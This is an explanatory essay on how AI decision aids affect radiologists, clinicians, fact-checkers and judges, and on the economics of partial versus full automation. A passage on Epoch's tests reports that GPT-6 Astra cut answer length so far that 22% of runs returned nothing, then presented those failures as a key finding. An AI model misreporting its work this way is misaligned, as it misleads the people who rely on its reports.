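The evidence for correlation neglect is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. Radiologists' stated probabilities don't match how often the panel found the condition. When the researchers correct the unaided reports for this mismatch, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.60 on the AI's evidence and 0.64 on the radiologist's own, but the version of the model with correlation neglect still fits best.

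Giving the software little weight limits the damage from double counting. In the invented case of the haze, a radiologist who gave the prediction full weight would have raised their estimate from 30% to 57%. Urging radiologists to trust the software more, without teaching them to allow for evidence they share with it, could therefore make some decisions worse.

### Dividing the cases instead

If radiologists use predictions badly, a hospital may do better to divide the cases between radiologists and software. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 cases and pays $10 per case for a radiologist's time. The radiologist would make 30 errors on the whole set, and the software would make 40. But the software is confident about 600 of the cases and makes only 6 errors on them, while the radiologist makes 20 errors on the other 400. Dividing the cases this way would result in 26 errors and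 reduce the cost of the radiologist's time from $10,000 to $4,000.

| Arrangement | Expert's time | Errors | Total cost at $100 per error | Total cost at $1,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | $10,000 | 30 | $13,000 | $40,000 |
| Full automation | $0 | 40 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Case sorting | $4,000 | 26 | $6,600 | $30,000 |

Case sorting costs $4,000 more in expert time than full automation and prevents 14 errors, so it is worthwhile if each error costs more than about $286. Using the expert alone is never the best choice in this example, because sorting takes less time and produces fewer errors.

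Sorting also results in fewer errors than using either the expert or the software alone, even though nobody combines two opinions about the same case, because each gets the cases it handles better. The expert would have made 10 errors on the software's 600 cases, and the software would have made 34 on the expert's 400.

Agarwal and colleagues solved the same problem with their own data on airspace opacity. They also valued a radiologist's time at $10 per case and treated the software as free. Each case could go to the software alone, to a radiologist without the prediction, or to a radiologist with it.

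If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the best policy gives almost all cases to the software. As the cost rises, radiologists get more cases, up to 51%, and they read most of these without seeing the prediction. The other 49% still go to the software even when a miss is extremely costly, because involving a radiologist would not improve those decisions. Compared with having a radiologist read every case, this policy saves about $4.90 per case and also reduces the harm from errors.

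If radiologists combined evidence perfectly, the policy would show them the prediction in a growing share of cases as the cost of a miss rose above $100. The software would still decide 21% of cases alone when a miss cost $10,000. The argument for withholding predictions therefore depends on radiologists continuing to make the mistakes they made in this experiment.

### How far the results apply

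CheXpert is software from 2019 that was built for research. It gave participants only a list of probabilities, whereas many commercial aids also mark where on the image they found something, which might make their advice easier to check. Newer software would probably beat more radiologists, but that would not necessarily favour using it as a decision aid, because it would also strengthen the case for letting it decide alone.

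The cases were old, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The participants still seem to have made an effort. They agreed with the panel about as often as the radiologists who originally read the X-rays did, and offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. But they could not phone the treating doctor, and the researchers had chosen only patients who had no earlier X-rays to compare.

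Using the panel's opinion as the standard is a more serious limitation, because some of the results depend on that choice. CheXpert beat 78% of the radiologists by the panel's standard, but only 43% to 48% when the researchers used the average view of the other participants instead. The finding that its predictions didn't help radiologists on average changed less. The predictions made radiologists slightly worse when the standard was the other participants' average view, and slightly better when the researchers kept the panel's average as a percentage instead of turning it into a yes or no.

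The benefit of the clinical history is also less certain than it looks. The panel that set the standard for accuracy saw the history, so participants who also saw it would tend to agree with the panel more. The benefit disappears when the standard comes from participants who saw only the image, though a correct assessment that relies on the history can then be counted as wrong. The benefit also nearly disappears when the researchers correct the radiologists' stated probabilities for miscalibration. The experiment is therefore only modest evidence that contextual information makes radiologists more accurate.

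The sorting policy also applies to one finding at a time. A hospital can skip the radiologist only if the software settles every finding on the X-ray. If a radiologist has to open the image anyway to look for a broken rib, leaving the airspace opacity to the software saves little time. The share of whole X-rays that software could safely handle alone is probably well below 49%.

Participants had little practice with CheXpert, although about 60% had used other AI tools in radiology. They got written instructions, a short video and fifty example cases. With months of daily use, they might learn when to rely on CheXpert, or they might become careless.

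The researchers calculated the sorting policy's results from readings that mixed easy and hard cases, rather than testing the policy on radiologists. Radiologists who knew that the software had already handled the clear cases might expect more disease in the rest, or might try harder.

### What to show and what to automate

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) addressed this last problem in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* by testing such policies directly, though on a different task. They recruited 1,501 people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw a probability from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was among the best in mid-2024.

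The economists first measured how often people were right at each probability the AI gave. When the AI gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they improved on the AI. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better to copy it. The economists used these results to design several policies and tested five of them on about 2,000 new participants. The table compares those five with the AI alone.

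| Policy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| Case sorting, people do not see the AI's probability | 74.7% |
| Case sorting, people see the AI's probability | 74.9% |

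Unlike the radiologists, these participants clearly benefited from the predictions when they had to decide every case, but the AI alone did better than they did with its help. Sorting the cases, so that the AI decided those it was confident about and people decided the rest, beat both approaches. Showing people the AI's probability for the remaining cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. The probability in those cases is close to the middle, so it contains little information.

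For this task, what to show people matters mainly if they have to make every decision. In that case, it is worth showing them the AI's prediction, and three broad levels work about as well as an exact number. People put in less effort when the prediction was close to certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement rated as certainly true than on one given even odds. But the economists estimate that this reduced effort only slightly affected the quality of people's own information.

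The fact-checkers also made a different mistake from the radiologists. They gave the AI's evidence roughly the right weight but trusted their own far too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The economists estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight on the AI would add only 0.1. They suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. This explanation is a guess, and it fits the radiologists less well after the correction that made their two weights nearly equal. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on AI recommendations, participants gave the AI less weight when they were more confident in their own first view.

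The August 2026 version of the fact-checking paper also estimates what happens as AI improves. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. If people respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, the best policy would send them 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5%. The advantage of sorting over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4, which even a small cost for people's time could cancel out. But these were ordinary people checking facts that the model could look up, whereas a radiologist may know things about a patient that a model could not find by searching.

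### Whether training could help

If radiologists could learn to combine evidence correctly, decision aids would become much more useful. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists to explore what training might teach. Across 15 findings, their yes-or-no answers agreed with the panel 90.09% of the time without AI and 90.61% with it. Among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy tended to gain more from AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation increase in this match.

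This suggests giving radiologists feedback on how often they are right when they feel sure. But the result is only a correlation, and better-calibrated radiologists might differ in other ways that help them use advice. It is also not statistically significant with some other measures of calibration. Choosing whom to assist by skill alone looks unpromising. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 of the participants and found that unaided performance did not reliably predict who would benefit.

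Knowing how often they are right also doesn't show radiologists which evidence the software has already used. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Alex Moehring called training people to combine probabilities "a hard task" and proposed instead training the software to focus on what the radiologist isn't already using. Radiologists could then keep treating its predictions as independent evidence without the harm this causes now. Such software would probably be a better decision aid but less accurate at deciding cases alone.

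## Decision aids in other trials and in daily practice

The radiologists who gained nothing on average from CheXpert were reading one kind of image with one program, so their result may not be typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, software alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and a person nearly always made the final decision after seeing the software's output.

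The results are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, people with software beat people without it by 0.64, which puts the average assisted person ahead of about 74% of unassisted people. But people with software did worse, by 0.23, than the better of the person alone and the software alone.

The result depended largely on whether people or the software did better alone. When people did better, combining the two produced a team gain of 0.46, and when the software did better, the combination fell short of the software by 0.54. One of the pooled papers found both patterns using the same design and equally accurate software. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the software 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55%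 of the time, the software 73% and the two together 69%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. That may be true, but correlation neglect would produce much the same pattern even if it weren't.

The result also depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as in most diagnosis, the combination did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did 0.19 better. That gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 of the 370 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. An aid that drafts a radiologist's report might therefore do better than one that offers a diagnosis, though few of these experiments involved tasks like writing a medical report.

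Picking the better of two noisy scores after the fact tends to overstate that score, so the true shortfall may be a little smaller than 0.23. But a shortfall also appeared with newer software. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

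Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the newer analysis also tested the AI without a person. The rest can show whether people do better with an aid than without one, but not whether they do better than the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the results on case sorting. But the researchers compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, so this result is tentative and needs further testing.

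### Doctors with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known trial of a chatbot as a diagnostic aid. In late 2023 the researchers randomly chose 25 of 50 American doctors to have access to OpenAI's GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference sources, and each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders, who did not know each doctor's group, awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

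The doctors' median diagnostic score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They gained almost nothing from using GPT-4, even though it scored 92% on its own.

The 92% should be read with caution. It comes from three runs on six cases, and GPT-4's lead over the unaided doctors could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 percentage points. The researchers had refined their prompt beforehand, whereas eight of the 50 doctors had never used a chatbot. The scoring probably also favours a program that fills in every box over a doctor who is short of time. As in the test of MAI-DxO, doctors had already gathered the facts.

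*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a similar trial in which GPT-4 did help doctors. The 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to manage a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored six to seven percentage points higher than those without it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report a larger improvement in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, which looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering a question and cites what it finds. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

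The paper's counts show that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 instances in which a doctor saw its answer, or 87.5%. The doctors did better with CORA than before, but worse than CORA alone. They avoided 31 of its 92 errors but gave a wrong final answer in 67 instances where CORA was right.

The doctors correctly answered some questions that CORA got wrong. Always choosing the better of the doctor's first answer and CORA's would have scored 94%, a clear gain for the team, but the doctors could not reliably tell which answer to choose.

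| Task | People alone | Software alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnostic cases (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

The citations were supposed to help with that choice, but they helped only when CORA was right. Doctors who had started with a wrong answer adopted CORA's correct one 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 instances if they thought a source supported CORA, and in 23 of 25 otherwise. These numbers are small, but citations seem to make advice more persuasive whether or not it is correct.

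CORA's benefit may also be somewhat overstated, because the same doctors answered before and after seeing its advice, and no comparison group took a second look without it. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* has the same weakness. In that study, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones.

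Medical students gained even more in a randomised trial, which avoids this problem. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the assisted students were right and none of the others were.

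Such results don't by themselves justify pairing a person with software. The pooled experiments suggest that an aid helps its user most when it is much better than the user, which is also when the user is least likely to add anything. A student's improvement from 32% to 77.5% shows that the software is useful, but it may not show that the student contributed anything.

### Language models in working clinics

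Penda Health runs a chain of clinics in Kenya, most of them in Nairobi. Its patients mainly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year in practice. In early 2025 it introduced AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's electronic notes during the visit. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may open, and a red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision.

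Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits across 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing who had used the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

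These reductions come from the second phase of the rollout. In the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and diagnostic and treatment errors fell by only 6% and 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others and showed each clinician how often they left problems unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. In the other group, where the software ran silently, it stayed at about 40%. Penda had also fixed delays that made some alerts arrive too late, so the drop can't be attributed to coaching alone.

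Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. The difference could be due to chance, and Penda reached only about 40% of patients. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

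A stricter test came a few months later in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues again randomised Penda's clinical officers and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Experts judged that treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate instead favours the AI group, with about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but it is also compatible with no effect. Because treatment failure was so rare, even a trial this large could miss a modest benefit.

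Reviewers again preferred the AI group's notes, including the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans. But the researchers found no improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition.

According to Michigan Public (2026), this trial also used GPT-4o, which is well behind current models. A better model might help, but bad advice does not seem to have been the main problem. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 sampled red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of them fully and 57% in part, and the experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

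Notes may improve so much more than patients' health because the software helps clinicians write better notes without making much difference to their care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each and revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

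The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who saw only the written notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The revised plans were also no closer to what those doctors did themselves. Laboratory tests showed no clear benefit either. The software discouraged some malaria tests that would have been negative, but it prompted needless tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

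The health workers were also poor at judging which of the model's recommendations to follow. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the workers followed about a third, but they chose the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's only slightly more often than if they had picked at random. The model's lack of contextual information explains some of the failure. When the researchers gave it the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers and the doctors.

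The Nigerian results make the 2025 error reductions at Penda less convincing, because the Penda panel also saw only notes. But the reductions may still have been real. Penda had spent weeks training its clinicians to use the tool, and they were treating their own patients, whereas the Nigerian health workers knew that a doctor would take over.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence for AI in a working health service comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had mammograms to screen for breast cancer. Half of the women, chosen at random, had their mammograms read by two radiologists, as is normal in Sweden. For the other half, software first rated each mammogram's risk of cancer from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. The radiologists could see the rating, and on higher-risk images the software also marked suspicious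 areas.

Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews them with the two earlier reports.

| Result | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
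| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, in both the interim and full results. For example, if a tenth of 1,000 women had the top rating, the hospital would need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, or 45% fewer.

For a woman with a rating of 9 or below, the software substitutes for the second radiologist, whose main job was to catch what the first one missed, and assists the remaining radiologist as a decision aid. This is partial automation but not case sorting, because a person still reads every mammogram.

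The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is less conclusive than it looks. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, are the most likely to reflect something the radiologists missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% less common to 18% more common. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have turned up at a later screening or after it, or would never have caused harm. Finding a slow cancer early may save a life or lead to needless treatment, and the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

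The trial also cannot show whether radiologists and AI together do better than the software alone, because it did not test the software alone. No group had a single radiologist reading without AI, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of the AI's marks and ratings from the benefit of having two people read the riskiest images. These gaps hardly matter to a screening programme choosing between the two ways of working, since AI-supported reading found more cancers with much less labour and no more false alarms.

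Decision aids also help doctors spot abnormalities during a procedure. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which software highlighted possible growths on live video from a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. The gain was mostly in small adenomas, and the trial did not measure cancers. Software cannot yet do a colonoscopy alone, because a person has to steer the camera.

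### Judges who overrule a risk score

Outside medicine, some of the best evidence on experts and software comes from American bail hearings. A statistical formula scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released, and a judge can follow its recommendation or override it. An override could improve the decision, because the judge sees the defendant and hears the lawyers, but it could also make the decision worse.

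Checking which is true is harder than checking a diagnosis. When a judge and the formula disagree about releasing a defendant, the court finds out how that person behaves after release only if the judge releases them. Comparing the judge and the formula only on released defendants would be misleading, because the judge chose whom to release.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, get around this by comparing stricter and more lenient judges, to whom courts assign cases more or less at random. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants with the same risk score. The first releases 60, and 12 of them, or 20%, miss court or commit a crime. The second releases 80, and 18 of them do so, or 22.5%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases all 100 gives a rate of 25%, or 25 people. The 40 people whom the first judge detained must then include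 about 13 who would have missed court or committed a crime, or about 33%. Since the people this judge detained were riskier than those released, the judge can evidently see something that the score leaves out. If the two rates had been equal, the judge's choices would have been no better than random.

Such estimates depend on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges in the data. With that caveat, the three economists found that 90% of judges did worse than the formula when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and they seemed to make more use of relevant information the formula lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

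An average across judges would hide the few whose overrides improve on the formula. Banning overrides would improve most judges' decisions but lose the contribution of those few. Allowing overrides only for judges with a good record would be better in principle, but a court would need many cases to tell a skilled judge from a lucky one. The results also concern only predictions of misconduct. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant has small children at home may be weighing the consequences differently from the formula rather than predicting badly.

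### When aids help, in the laboratory and in practice

A team gain requires the person to be right in some cases where the software is wrong, and to recognise those cases. The people classifying birds met both conditions. The dermatologists met the first but largely failed the second, scoring 82.6% when 94% was possible. Most bail judges also seem to fail the second, whatever they know about the defendant.

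An aid can improve on the unaided person under much weaker conditions. It has to be good enough, and the person has to notice its advice and act on it in time. Most of these conditions are easy to meet in a laboratory, where the advice is on the screen and the participant has little else to do. At Penda, meeting them took faster software and weeks of coaching. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how much an aid will help when a hospital introduces it without similar work.

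Laboratory experiments can understate how much decision aids help. The radiologists in the CheXpert experiment had little practice with the software, and they read images one at a time under a fixed arrangement. The Swedish programme used its software to decide which images a second radiologist should read, a use that most laboratory experiments do not test. That may be why the programme did so much better, although the two studies also differ in the software, the disease and the measure of success.

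The choice of measure probably explains more of the disagreement than the setting does. Language models look best when graders mark written answers, somewhat worse when doctors review notes from real visits, and worst when researchers follow the patients or ask a doctor who has examined them. Part of this is unavoidable because most people who visit a clinic recover whatever the clinician does. But a hospital that buys an aid because of its effect on written cases could easily be disappointed by its effect in patients.

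Field trials rarely show whether the software would have done better alone. A clinic could run the software silently, as Penda did for its comparison group, and record what it would have recommended. That would show how often the clinician and the software disagree but not which was right, because each patient gets only one treatment. Researchers would face the same problem as with the detained defendants.

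## Why the last stretch of automating a task costs the most

A hospital might keep its radiologists even if software read most scans better than they did, because software good enough to work unchecked can cost far more than software good enough to help. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) builds a model around this idea, in which a firm decides how accurate its software should be. The paper concludes that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not only a step towards full automation. Its estimates support this for firms that build their own software, but not for a supplier that serves the whole economy.

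### How a firm chooses the accuracy of its software

The model covers tasks in which a worker looks at something and picks from a fixed set of answers, such as whether an X-ray is normal. A firm needs Y such decisions, each takes a worker τ hours, and an hour costs w. A share δ of the work is visual, and the software can't do the rest. If the firm uses software with accuracy a, workers save a share r(a) of the time they spent on the visual part, but the firm has to pay κ(a, Y) for the software. It picks the accuracy that minimises

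wτY × [1 − δ r(a)] + κ(a, Y)

and adopts the software only if this total is below wτY, the cost of leaving everything to people.

The software's cost covers engineers, labelled examples, and computing power for training and daily use. The engineers cost about $3.5 million over five years whatever the accuracy, an estimate based on an IBM forecasting project. The other costs climb with accuracy. To find out how fast, the researchers trained an image classifier in 80 different set-ups and fitted a formula for the uncertainty left in its answers. Apart from a scaling factor, it is

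A/D^p + B/T^q + C/M^s + G,

where D is the number of training images, T the number of training steps, M the size of the model, and the other letters are constants. When there are only two possible answers, q is about 0.4. Ten times as many training steps therefore shrink the second term by a factor of 2.5, and shrinking it by 2.5 again takes a hundred times as many steps as at the start.

To convert accuracy into working time, Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that corresponds roughly to the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to reach the answer. Picking one of 500 equally likely species takes about nine questions, since a good question halves the list. The share of labour saved is

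r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req),

up to a maximum of 1. H_task is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, H_AI is what remains after the software's answer, and H_req is what remains when a typical worker has finished. The formula assumes that people's working time is proportional to the uncertainty they have to remove. The evidence for this comes mainly from laboratory studies of how quickly people react or read.

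In one of the paper's examples, a zoologist identifies an animal from 500 possible species. A small system trained on 25,000 images removes 35% of the uncertainty, which is like narrowing the list to 56 species. A system trained on four times the images with a hundred times the computation removes 75%, leaving about five species. For a two-way choice, such as whether a part is defective, the same increase raises the uncertainty removed only from 80% to 91%. In both examples, 100% would mean a perfect answer.

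Each unit of uncertainty removed saves the same amount of labour but costs more than the last, so there are three possible results:

- The firm automates nothing if the software costs more than it saves at every level of accuracy.
- It automates partially if the software pays for itself, but further improvements start to cost more than they save before the software matches a typical worker.
- It automates fully if improvements keep paying for themselves up to that point and the total saving covers the total cost.

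"Fully" here refers only to the visual part of the task. A truck driver whose software inspects the vehicle may still have to listen to the engine.

### One firm or the whole economy

The researchers applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations. They asked 3,778 people how often competent employees make mistakes on these tasks, and how often someone guessing blindfolded would be wrong. The respondents, whom the paper calls domain experts, were members of an online survey panel who said they were familiar with the occupation. GPT-4o estimated how many separate judgements each task involves and how many possible answers each has, and five researchers checked its estimates.

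If every firm has to develop its own software, the tasks worth automating account for about 11% of the pay for this visual work. They account for almost all of it if one supplier can sell the same system to everyone.

| Who shares one system | Share of pay worth automating | By full automation | By partial automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in one firm | 10.8% | 2.4% | 8.4% |
| Workers in the whole economy | 99.6% | 95.8% | 3.8% |

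Suppose that inspectors cost $100,000 a year each and spend a tenth of their time on a visual check. Software that did the whole check would save $10,000 per inspector per year, so a firm would need about 70 inspectors to recover the cost of the engineers over five years. A supplier whose customers employed 70,000 inspectors could recover it by charging $50 per inspector. Automating the last stretch, from 90% to 100% of the labour saved, would be worth $70,000 a year to the firm with 70 inspectors and $70 million a year to the supplier's customers, but the development work would cost the same either way.

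These results undercut the paper's emphasis on partial automation. Even sharing a system within a single narrow industry raises the share worth automating to 96.7%. Partial automation seems likely to last only where each firm needs its own system, or where the choice is as complex as identifying species.

The estimates for shared systems are optimistic because they assume a task is the same everywhere. A hospital whose scanners or patients differ from those in the training images may need its own examples, testing and monitoring, which brings back a fixed cost for each hospital. The model also leaves out the supplier's profit. Even the highest estimate is less than 4% of all American pay, since most work isn't visual.

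### Savings that arrive all at once

In the model, labour savings grow steadily as software improves. In practice, someone who has to check every case may save little time until the software is good enough for them to stop checking. The radiologists who saw CheXpert's predictions took 4% longer per case, and the Kenyan clinicians also took longer with their software. The Swedish breast screening programme saved a lot of labour by dropping most second readings.

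In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models some of the regular tasks of staff at the research group Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would an employee's. In October 2026 the best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then presented those failures as a key finding, a mistake that takes someone who understands the experiment to catch.

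*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a further round of testing in November with six models. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. These results slightly understate what models can do, because Epoch had already removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work.

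Suppose a report takes four hours to write. A draft that needs an hour of checking and an hour of repairs saves two hours, while a draft that can go out unread saves four. The last improvement, which removes the need for checking and repairs, may cost the most, but it also saves as much time as all the earlier ones together. This especially weakens the economic case for decision aids. Case sorting avoids the problem because it takes whole cases off the expert's list.

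### How accurate software has to be

People make mistakes too, so software doesn't have to be perfect to replace them. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) lists studies of how unreliable human examiners are. In a British clinical examination for doctors, differences in strictness between examiners changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. In another study, 28 people who graded programming work with a shared marking scheme hardly agreed with one another and were inconsistent even when they graded the same work again.

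Li and colleagues set their target at the typical worker's accuracy, so a simple task may have no expensive last stretch. The small system for two-way choices removes 80% of the uncertainty. By the paper's formula for converting accuracy into uncertainty, a worker who is right 95% of the time leaves more uncertainty than that system does. A firm with such workers could therefore automate the task fully without paying for a hundred times as much training.

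General-purpose models also remove much of the development cost, because they come already trained and millions of users share the expense. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that Claude Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). A case that takes 5,000 tokens to describe and 1,000 to answer would cost 8 cents. Longer tasks cost more, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price for many tasks. Buyers still have to connect the model to their own systems and test it.

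Any given level of accuracy also gets cheaper over time. The paper assumes that the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.22 each year. At that rate, the money that trains the small system today would pay for a hundred times as much training in 23 years. If better methods also halved the computation needed each year, it would take about five years. The paper may also overstate the current cost, because it gives its reference processor's speed as 4 trillion operations an hour, when such a processor does that many in a second.

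Some organisations can skip the last stretch by correcting errors afterwards. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes university programming exams in which software questioned 247 students and recorded their grades before any person checked them. Students made 23 appeals to the teaching assistants over 461 graded results. Of these, 13 came from one recurring error, which the staff corrected for every student affected. Running the system took an assistant about 40 hours over the semester, while human examiners would have needed about 146 hours for the examining alone. But appeals catch only the mistakes that someone notices and wants to report. Few students would appeal against a grade that was too high, and a patient with a missed tumour wouldn't know to appeal.

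### Right on average and right every time

Most tests of software report how often it is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how much lower the score is when a model has to be right every time. Its 544 questions are easy for most people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row, averaged 86%.

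The drop would be much larger if errors fell at random. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time, so random errors would give it a 70% chance of answering a question correctly 16 times in a row. Its actual score on that measure was 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking a model the same question twice can expose inconsistent answers, but not an error that it repeats every time.

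About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and extra computing power did little to prevent them. Raising Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort improved its consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematics and rule-following, but by only 3 points on vision. Paying for more reasoning may therefore not be enough to finish automating visual tasks.

These results probably exaggerate how unreliable the models are in ordinary use, because the researchers selected questions that at least one model had got wrong. People were right on 90.8% of single tries at the original questions, a lower rate than that of the best models, and the study did not test whether people were consistent. Software built for one kind of scan might also be more consistent than a general-purpose model.

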